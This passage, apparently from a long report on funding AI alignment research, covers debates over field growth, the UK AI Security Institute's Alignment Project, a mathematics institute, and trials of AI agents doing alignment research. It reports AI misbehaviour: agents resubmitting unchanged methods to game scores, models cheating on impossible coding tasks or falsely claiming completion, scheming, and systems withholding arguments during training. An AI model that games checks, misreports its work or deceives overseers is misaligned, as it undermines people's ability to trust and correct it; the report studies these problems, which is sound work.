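If reviewers stay accurate, the extra money nearly quadruples the number of good projects, although the funder spends almost twice as much per good project. If reviewers can't tell good projects from bad ones, they still fund slightly more good projects than before. The number falls only if reviewers come to prefer bad projects. Wentworth expected them to, because researchers who had succeeded by the wrong standards would defend those standards.

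The table is based on the assumption that people can use good work once someone has paid for it. Wentworth also doubted this, and used a folk tale to illustrate how hard it can be to find good work among the rest. A farmer ties a ribbon round the tree that marks a leprechaun's gold, goes home for a shovel, and returns to find a ribbon on every tree. In the table's last row, a newcomer choosing projects to learn from would have to look at about 22 to find a good one.

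Wentworth was confident that a huge budget spent indiscriminately would achieve less than a tenth of what its size suggested, but he was unsure whether it would do harm. He became confident of harm only when he also considered that some of the money would help make AI more capable.

### Reasons to fund the field anyway

The reader who had asked about the $100 billion replied that large, wasteful fields still produce more knowledge than tiny ones, and that three hundred perfectly coordinated people would have achieved much less against cancer than the existing research system has. This is a good objection to limiting alignment to a few hundred people, but it doesn't establish how much a funder should pay for the next thousand. Another commenter noted that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so it could grow a great deal before its size alone became a problem. The crowding that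 economists and sociologists have measured in other sciences was clearest in much larger fields.

Machine learning is a closer comparison than medicine. The field is huge, and governments pay for much of the academic work, yet it has made rapid progress. A commenter suggested that quick experiments keep its standards high, with help from leading conferences that accept only about a quarter of papers. Alignment experiments on existing models have some of the same advantages. Wentworth accepted that interpretability work often gets good feedback. However, he thought today's experiments can't reveal the most dangerous failures, so a field that rewards quick feedback could neglect them.

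Another commenter cited mathematics in France, where the state pays for many permanent academic posts. French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the subject's best-known prize, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas it is much harder to check whether a paper on alignment applies to real AI systems. As someone else in the discussion observed, the mathematics in such a paper can be correct and still have nothing to do with them.

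Extra funding can also serve as insurance. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why OpenAI gave $7.5 million to outside research while running its own alignment teams. OpenAI's staff work mostly on methods that should improve along with the models. If those methods stop working on more capable systems, OpenAI wants other people to have been working on ideas that don't depend on them. A funder can accept a high failure rate on this kind of work because its value comes from the cases in which the main approach fails.

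This works only if the projects differ. A funder who judges every proposal by the same standard will probably fund similar projects, however many organisations receive grants. Wentworth's argument is therefore partly a reason for funders to use different judges, which they can do while also spending more.

Critics who agree that most alignment research is useless disagree about which part. Wentworth worries about experiments that are easy to run but don't address the hard questions. Others dismiss theory by people who have never trained a model. If three critics each rejected 70% of projects, and their opinions were unrelated, about 66% of projects would satisfy at least one of them, but fewer than 3% would satisfy all three. A funder who backed only the projects that nobody rejected would spend very little and might still miss important work.

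### Proposals for projects that only a government could afford

Nicholas Kross, who writes about alignment, took the optimistic side further by asking what an organisation as rich as the US government could do. His suggestions included a guaranteed income for everyone who works only on alignment, a town where they could live rent-free, schools and universities devoted to the subject, and research into how far people can learn the habits of mind alignment requires. He thought useful contributions might require such rare ability that money should go mainly into finding and training people.

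Several commenters asked how to recognise real work. One asked how a guaranteed income would distinguish researchers from people who only claimed to be doing research, and noted that ordinary grants already deal with this by having applicants compete and report results. The same commenter compared teaching alignment on its own to teaching safety engineering to students who know no engineering. Another thought one town would be a bad place to explore unusual ideas, and preferred many small, short collaborations. A third favoured expanding work in universities, which already have staff, students and buildings.

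Two commenters disagreed about whether the field should grow quickly. One said that each new person burdens those already there and doesn't always bring benefits. The other strongly disagreed and hoped for a million alignment researchers and a budget of over $100 billion a year, arguing that medicine advances faster, however inefficiently, when more people join it. Neither had a way to estimate the size of these effects.

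One of Kross's cheaper ideas is an office that would check theorists' results and write them out formally, so that theorists would not have to wait months for someone to do it. Funders could support it without settling much of the argument over which approach to alignment is best, because the office could hire people who are good at proofs but have no view on that question. It would catch errors, but it would not screen out correct results that are irrelevant. Funders could pay for similar checks on experiments by hiring independent teams to repeat them, which is how psychologists discovered that many of their published findings did not replicate.

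### Where the money goes and who uses the results

If funders favor measurable work, grants should go mainly to evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and other experiments, with little left for theory. Nobody appears to have published figures that would settle this. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call covered 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a page that compiles facts about the funder, but the page doesn't give the amount for each area. To produce a breakdown, somebody would have to sort more than 200 grants by hand, and many would belong in several categories.

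The AI Safety Fund is a small example of money going where Wentworth would expect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share a little over $5 million. The fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. None was for interpretability, training methods or theory, although a project can still touch on them. Apollo Research, for instance, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from the outside.

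Larger grants in 2026 also supported theory. Coefficient Giving promised up to $160 million to Resolution, which works on both theory and experiments, and $10 million to an institute for mathematicians. The UK government's Alignment Project, which also has a strong interest in theory, had awarded about $36 million. These commitments total more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical team gave to all kinds of research in 2025. They make it hard to argue that funders support only what they can measure, though they don't show that theory now gets the largest share, because each also pays for other work.

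Finding out what became of funded work is even harder. No public study seems to have tracked a set of alignment grants to see whether AI developers used the results or other researchers built on them. Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of research directions partly because they often met outsiders who did not know what developers would find useful. This suggests that much outside work begins without a clear user in mind.

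Citations would be a poor way to fill this gap because, if Wentworth is right, researchers in a field with bad standards would cite each other's bad work heavily. A better study would trace the safety measures that developers apply to new models back to the research behind each one and find out who funded it. This would still undervalue theory meant for systems that don't exist yet, so a funder would also need to judge, for example, whether a theorist's result had ruled out an approach that others were about to try.

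### Writing alignment problems for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tried to make alignment easier to divide among people who don't already work on it. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes the institute's method. The researchers take a proposed way of aligning a system and sketch a safety case, a structured argument that the system would be safe. They look for claims in the argument that nobody can yet support, then try to turn each gap into a question that an existing discipline knows how to study.

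Their main example is debate, in which developers train AI systems to argue with each other so that honest answers win. A developer who relied on it would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
- Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

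The UK AI Security Institute says that most of its questions on debate can be studied without progress on the others. For example, a computer scientist can work on the rules of the debate game while someone else studies how behaviour changes after release. The institute also says that ten times as many theorists could find work on existing problems. This is the most direct claim by any funder that alignment theory has room to grow. However, the institute was recruiting such theorists at the time, and it acknowledges in the same document that many of its problems were not yet concrete enough to work on.

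Researchers can work on the parts separately, but that doesn't make each part valuable on its own. If each of the four claims had an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole argument would have only a 66% chance of holding. Researchers could settle three of the claims and still not know whether debate was safe.

The UK AI Security Institute used this approach for the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. The institute's list of problems, *Our priority research areas*, has sections for different disciplines. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the institute invites economists to study what incentives would lead AI agents to behave well when they act strategically. *Cognitive Science* covers the biases of people who judge a model's answers during training, since the model can learn their mistakes. *Learning Theory* covers why a model that does well in training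 can behave unsafely elsewhere, and *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* covers how to turn conceptual difficulties into tasks that researchers can measure.

Dividing a problem can bring back the difficulty Wentworth described, and benchmarks are an example. A good benchmark lets thousands of people compare methods without agreeing on a theory. But it is also a new proxy, and if it measures the wrong thing, that is what they will all get better at.

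The list also reflects its authors' interests. They chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated, and explained that some sections are more detailed because they or their collaborators had worked on them. Debate gets a lot of space. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed it, and much of the list builds on his later work. A donor who supported both Resolution and the Alignment Project would therefore have made bets that are less independent than the different names suggest.

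### One problem that an outsider can solve

The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes a question about debate that a funder can give to researchers from outside the field. Complexity theorists study how much computing different problems require. Many have never worked on AI safety, but they are used to proving how a weak checker can supervise a powerful but untrustworthy system.

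In ordinary debate, a dishonest system can defend a false answer with a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere. It can construct the argument with fairly little effort, while an honest opponent might need an impossibly long time to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Prover-estimator debate is a newer version intended to avoid it. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim whose estimate it disputes, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The estimator only has to give estimates that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the mistake.

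Suppose the systems split each claim into ten and do this five times. The full argument then has 100,000 small claims at the bottom, but the debate follows a single path down to one of them, and a person judges only that one.

The protocol requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover. The known upper limit on how much more includes factors for the number of splits, the number of claims in each split, the error the developer will tolerate, and stability, which is roughly how little the final answer changes when the estimates are slightly off. The institute wants someone to remove one of these factors or prove that it is necessary.

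Made-up numbers show why that would matter. If the extra computing were simply the number of claims in a split, multiplied by the number of splits and divided by the tolerated error, then ten claims, five splits and an error of 1% would give

10 × 5 / 0.01 = 5,000.

The estimator would need 5,000 times the prover's computing power. A proof that the number of claims in each split doesn't matter would cut this to 500 times. The actual formula is more complicated, but improving it would have the same kind of effect.

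A complexity theorist could start from the published proof and work on this problem without forming an opinion about AI risk. She would know when she had finished, because she would have either a better limit or a proof that no better one exists. Other theorists could check her work, and a funder who did not understand it could pay them to do so. She would also need little of an alignment researcher's time, because the question has already been chosen, and choosing it took much of the research taste that newcomers spend years learning.

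Her result would not show that debate works. The existing proof assumes that everyone knows which parts of an argument are unstable, which the UK AI Security Institute considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. A system might also hold back its best arguments in training so that training doesn't reinforce them, or exploit mistakes that people reliably make. If any of these problems made debate unworkable, developers would have no use for her theorem, even though it would still be true. Whoever put the question on the list is responsible for that risk, and paying more theorists to answer the question doesn't reduce the risk.

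Another problem on the same list, how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, is harder to delegate. Suppose an AI system gives five reasons for believing that a plan is safe, each three times as likely to appear if the plan is safe as if it is not. Someone who started at even odds and treated the reasons as independent would reach odds of 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. If all five came from a single source, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75%. Theorists can work out what kind of independence a proof requires. They are also asked how to recognise independent evidence in practice, but the right method probably differs between engineering, medicine and philosophy, and no proof would show that they had found it.

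The list therefore makes some of alignment much easier to delegate, but the rest is about as hard to delegate as before. A commenter on the institute's plans did not expect debate to succeed, but thought work on many of the smaller problems would be useful whichever approach succeeded. The commenter also warned that some of these problems, such as systematic human error, might become as large as the whole alignment problem once someone tried to define them precisely.

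### What the Alignment Project's first round bought

The fund began with £15 million from the British government and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. First-stage results were due only a week later, on 17 September, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors considered each project's relevance, feasibility and originality, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. They shortlisted 101 proposals, and the institute's staff helped the applicants improve them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full versions, and by early 2026 the institute had chosen 60.

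New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had meanwhile raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project on average, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the additional £12 million paid for about 27 more. OpenAI described its contribution of about £5.6 million as a way to fund more projects that had already passed review. In this case, the extra money funded more research projects within months, and the fund did not have to lower its first-stage standard.

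On the same figures, this supply would run out quickly. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the average price would have cost about another £18 million. After that, the fund would have had to go back to the 700 or more applications it had already turned down. Some of those were probably good, since a brief first assessment will miss unusual ideas. But AI donors may soon bring much more money than one shortlist could use.

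Three of the funded projects show how much the work varies. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember or forget about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. Four of the funded projects are Canadian and receive up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

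Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli were all already established in other fields, so the fund reached people beyond the usual alignment organisations, and it could do so without waiting for new mentors. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also offers each team an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which takes much less of that researcher's time than supervising a beginner.

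The Alignment Project also had technical staff to write the questions, and its advisory board included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Wentworth had feared that a government would leave the choice of projects to politicians with no knowledge of the subject. But the fund is thousands of times smaller than $100 billion a year, and a small group of experts could not have read a thousand times as many proposals. In a small field, the people best able to judge proposals are also likely to have ties to applicants, as Bengio's link to LawZero shows.

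The institute's announcements cover awards and plans but include no research findings from the 60 projects. Most of the grantees had held their money for less than a year by late 2026, a short time for theoretical work. The first evidence of success will probably be a solved problem from the list. Stronger evidence would be a developer changing how it trains or tests models because of such a solution. The institute could also compare the 60 funded teams with the 41 that just missed out, by checking which teams were still working on alignment after the grants ended.

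The institute had expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it did expect to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared for a second round had to look elsewhere for funding, and a fund that runs only once can't build up a new group of specialists.

### An institute for mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman's new institute takes a different approach to the same shortage of well-defined problems. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects, according to Jackson's interview in the Süddeutsche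 Zeitung, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. Its first research semester begins in January 2027.

Many mathematicians seem willing to work on alignment. The organisers of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a six-week programme in late 2025, wrote that many wanted to contribute but had no clear way to do so. An institute can help by having mathematicians and AI researchers work out the questions together over several months. This suits people who would rather find a problem than pick one from a list, but it takes more time from the few who understand both subjects.

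Coefficient Giving relied on a proxy when it made its initial $10 million grant. It approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation about the institute, too soon to find out whether new mathematics will make AI systems safer. Tsimerman's Fields Medal is excellent evidence that he can recognise good mathematics and attract good mathematicians, but much weaker evidence that he knows which mathematics matters for alignment. Critch's experience partly makes up for this. The size of the grant also limits the risk, since employing 40 theorists at $250,000 a year each would use it up in one year, and MAISI is already looking for other donors.

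The institute's stated aim is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI, as Hemmadi (2026) reported for The Logic. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) bases its case on the precision and rigour that mathematics brings to the foundations of a technology. Precision would also help funders, because a theorem states exactly what has been proved and under which assumptions. Funders would still have to check whether those assumptions hold for the models that companies build.

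MAISI also plans to bypass academic peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Journals can take years to review a difficult proof, while AI companies release new models every few months. Mathematicians can find mistakes in a proof after publication, so skipping review may reduce accuracy only slightly. Journal reviewers could tell MAISI little about whether a theorem applies to real models, so it will depend on the AI companies and safety organisations it intends to work with, which can test its assumptions on those models.

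## Trials of compute and AI systems in place of scarce researchers

Besides bringing in mathematicians, a funder could get around the shortage of experienced alignment researchers by buying computing power and running AI systems that do some of the research. Alignment groups can get more compute quickly, because they are small customers of very large suppliers and can rent much more without raising the price. Getting useful research out of that compute is harder.

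### OpenAI's promise of compute in 2023

OpenAI made an early, large attempt in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team aimed to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use compute to run it on a large scale. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

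This doesn't show whether 20% would have been enough, since the team lasted less than a year and, by Leike's account, was short of compute. But a company's pledge of compute is worth little if the company also wants the machines for its products. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, so if a company's supply triples, 20% of the old total becomes less than 7% of the new one.

A non-profit with its own money can rent compute without asking a product team, but AI companies may not give outsiders their newest models.

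### What a safety team can buy now

A safety team needs processors to train and test models. It also needs tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, to run AI agents that write code, read papers and attempt proofs. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on both. It wants the processors for small and medium-sized experiments and doesn't plan any large training runs.

Some experiments are cheap. In a trial at Anthropic described below, each attempt to improve a small model took about 30 minutes on one processor. At an assumed price of $5 an hour, 150 attempts would cost $375.

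Other work could use almost any budget. The forum discussion *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* quotes Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who thought that finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, would take much more compute than training it had. Features are the concepts a model represents internally. The researchers also doubted whether a complete list of them was the right goal. A funder could pay for the whole search and still learn little about whether the model was safe.

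### Research that a computer can score

Leike later joined Anthropic and helped run a trial on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, a problem his OpenAI team had also studied. The problem stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored methods from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

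Anthropic announced the trial in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The gain was much smaller on a model that people actually use. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, results improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had adapted the method badly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the newer Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems in August. They picked ten widely studied failures that a released model might plausibly show.

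| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
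| Social bias | Changes what it writes because of someone's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how far training had moved the model towards a perfect score of 1:

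share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 50%, 50% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 23%, compared with 35% for an ordinary average. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

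For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit its code to another AI system for approval. The agent then trained a small model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's findings on a forum. They could not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly lowered the trained model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

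Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more widely.

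Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They excluded all the flagged attempts from their reported results.

### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

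The agents also cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. That excludes the cost of the processors and of building the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it scored. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved a score by three points, the top-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

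The comparison also depends on whether the agents are measured against the average human result or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea, which suggests that the best researcher closed around two-thirds of the gap in a single attempt. A research group would use its best idea rather than its average one.

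In the August trial, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the April trial, in which agents did much better when people gave each one a different direction. But all the August agents began with a survey of human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and removing the survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, though this compares only one run with the survey and one without. The agents probably needed published research, though they may not have needed a researcher's advice that week.

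In a separate test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had been optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and that audit covered only these ten failures, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The blog version of their study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better.

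### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked it to write its own paper. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

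The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for processors. They reviewed literature, dealt with faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, handling the engineering almost entirely without help. Most of Kirgis's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

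Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to ones the original researchers had considered, and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach.

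More money would not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full amount in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose. The paper it produced had many of the same weaknesses.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could do better.

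### How much of alignment has a score

Opus 4.8 did well in one trial and badly in the other, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Chen's agents could submit a method, get a score and try again, and they could succeed by refining a published technique. Kirgis's agents had to produce something original and judge whether a failed experiment had ruled out an idea or had just been too small.

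Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work, like that of Chen's agents, aims to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, researchers interpret experiments and use them to make predictions that others can test. To evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or an argument about a danger nobody has yet observed, people can mostly just think and argue.

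Carlsmith classes much of current alignment research as normal science. He is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging normal science in physics and biology. He is more worried about automating conceptual research, where experts often disagree for decades, and he expects that making very capable AI systems safe will require some conceptual research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that even tasks that look easy to check involve judgment. An agent testing a model for bad behaviour must choose what to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an odd answer. Someone must then decide what the results imply about a more capable model in situations that nobody can safely test.

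Most projects therefore mix the two kinds of work, which limits how much time automation can save. Suppose 70% of a project's hours go to programming and running experiments, and agents cut those hours to zero. The remaining 30% takes as long as before, so a researcher can finish about 3.3 times as many projects. Cheaper or faster agents would not raise that number.

Alignment may also be harder to automate than work that makes AI more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK institute's alignment team, suggests that for some alignment tasks there is no safe way to give an agent feedback from real outcomes. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that companies can judge capability by whether customers pay, and can try again when a model disappoints, but might not get a second chance after releasing a powerful misaligned system. If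 alignment is harder to automate, a donor who makes automated researchers available to everyone could speed up capabilities more than alignment.

### When to trust an automated result

Carlsmith asks what would justify trusting research from an AI system. People can examine the output, for example by repeating an experiment or checking a proof. They can also examine the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it after learning who wrote it. Researchers can test an AI system on questions whose answers they know and study its internal workings, then decide how far to trust it on other questions.

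This is easier with people, because a manager usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to find the truth. An AI system may have learned to produce whatever its trainers approved of. It might even be scheming, which means deliberately misleading people in pursuit of its own goals.

Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, then use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. Thousands of experiments could show, for instance, when a debate between AI systems helps people judge an argument they can't follow. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build AI systems that match top human experts without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He aims only for that level at first, because checking such work should be much easier than checking a superintelligence's. He also thinks the plan could fail for lack of compute, money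 or staff.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that reviewers miss even when no AI system is scheming. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, and human reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training the agent to satisfy the reviewers might reduce those 80 to eight but leave the other 20. The work would be better, but reviewers would catch only eight of the 28 remaining errors and would probably trust the work more.

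AI systems can also make mistakes that a person is unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test measures. If copies of the same model do most of the research, they may share a blind spot, so that ten studies provide little more evidence than one.

Current models misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and, 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Researchers can catch this when they know a task is impossible, but in alignment research they often don't know the right answer.

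This argument matters most if developers rely on AI systems to decide whether the next model is safe. It is much weaker against having agents search for better training methods while people interpret the results.

### Whether institutions are the limit

If better models will soon do most alignment research, a donor might save money and spend it on AI labour later. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the belief behind this plan, which is that a lack of capable AI holds back alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

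The position paper rejects this, arguing that structural barriers are the main limit and that progress on automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity. If it is right, saving most of the money for the critical period would be a mistake. An organisation that receives $500 million at the start of those months would still have to recruit people, negotiate access to models and set up secure computers, and could lose half the time to preparation.

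Chen's study gives this argument some support. Before the agents could do anything useful, people had to choose and validate benchmarks, keep the hidden test data out of reach and build the system that checked code. The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute was also an institutional failure. But Kirgis's agents had tools, reviewers and unspent money, and they still gave up on good ideas too early. This looks like a limit of the models that better ones might remove. Institutions and models can both limit the work at the same time, which is a reason to prepare now but leave some of the AI labour to buy later.

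### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution is betting that mathematical theory can make automated research easier to check. It thinks recent models are good enough at mathematics and programming for this to work. In its launch post, Resolution says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Its researchers would use theory to make predictions, have agents test them, and discard ideas that failed either the theory or the tests.

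To see how two kinds of check could help, suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are sound. Suppose also that an experimental check passes 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones, and that a theoretical check has the same pass rates.

| Checks used | Sound results left | Unsound results left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Experiments | 45 | 95 | 32% |
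| Experiments and theory, with unrelated mistakes | 41 | 10 | 81% |
| Experiments and theory, when half of the unsound results that pass experiments also pass theory | 41 | 48 | 46% |

With both checks, a senior researcher would read about 50 results instead of 1,000, and most would be worth the time. Much of that benefit disappears if the same mistaken assumption affects both the theory and the experiments. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof won't give full confidence.

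Resolution plans to have 40–80 staff within two years, with research directors who choose their own projects and hire their own teams. It expects most of its impact to come from automation, which means buying a very large number of tokens. It initially set out to raise $100–150 million, and would seek at least ten times as much if agents prove able to explore many lines of research at once. It argues that a large organisation can afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models.

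Two of Resolution's founders, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the paper with Bowkis about undetected errors. They are pursuing automation even though they know the case against it, and Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. It also says today's models lack the research taste of the best people, who know which theorems to prove and which definitions to use. Its plan therefore relies on experienced researchers to direct the agents.

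### What happens to the demand for mentors

Agents could ease the shortage of mentors in research that has a good automatic score. Junior researchers need managers, but Chen's agents improved their methods for two days without anyone advising them. Wen and colleagues hope that giving agents well-defined problems will free researchers for vaguer ones that need human judgment.

They also expect designing evaluations to replace running experiments as the main constraint. Somebody has to decide which failures matter, notice when a benchmark measures the wrong thing and replace it when it becomes too easy for newer models. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods. Most of the human work would need experienced researchers.

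Cheap agents could produce far more than those people can read. At $4 an hour, $10 million in model fees buys 2.5 million hours of agent work. If senior researchers spent one minute reading the results of each hour, they would need about 42,000 hours, or a full year's work for 23 people. Halving the price would double the reading, unless automatic checks discarded most of the results first.

In the near term, automation is therefore more likely to raise the demand for senior judgment than to reduce it. It could also shrink the future supply of mentors if organisations train fewer newcomers. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and admits that this may hurt those people's opportunities. It also acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who can found organisations, because it is trying to recruit them. Resolution has asked for ideas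 on creating posts for younger researchers with their own agendas, and donors could fund these posts.

AI reviewers might eventually take over some of the senior work. In Kirgis's trial, they raised many of the experts' main objections but buried them among minor ones. They also rejected almost every draft, so they may reject most papers regardless of quality. Researchers could test this by giving them a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and checking whether they can tell them apart.
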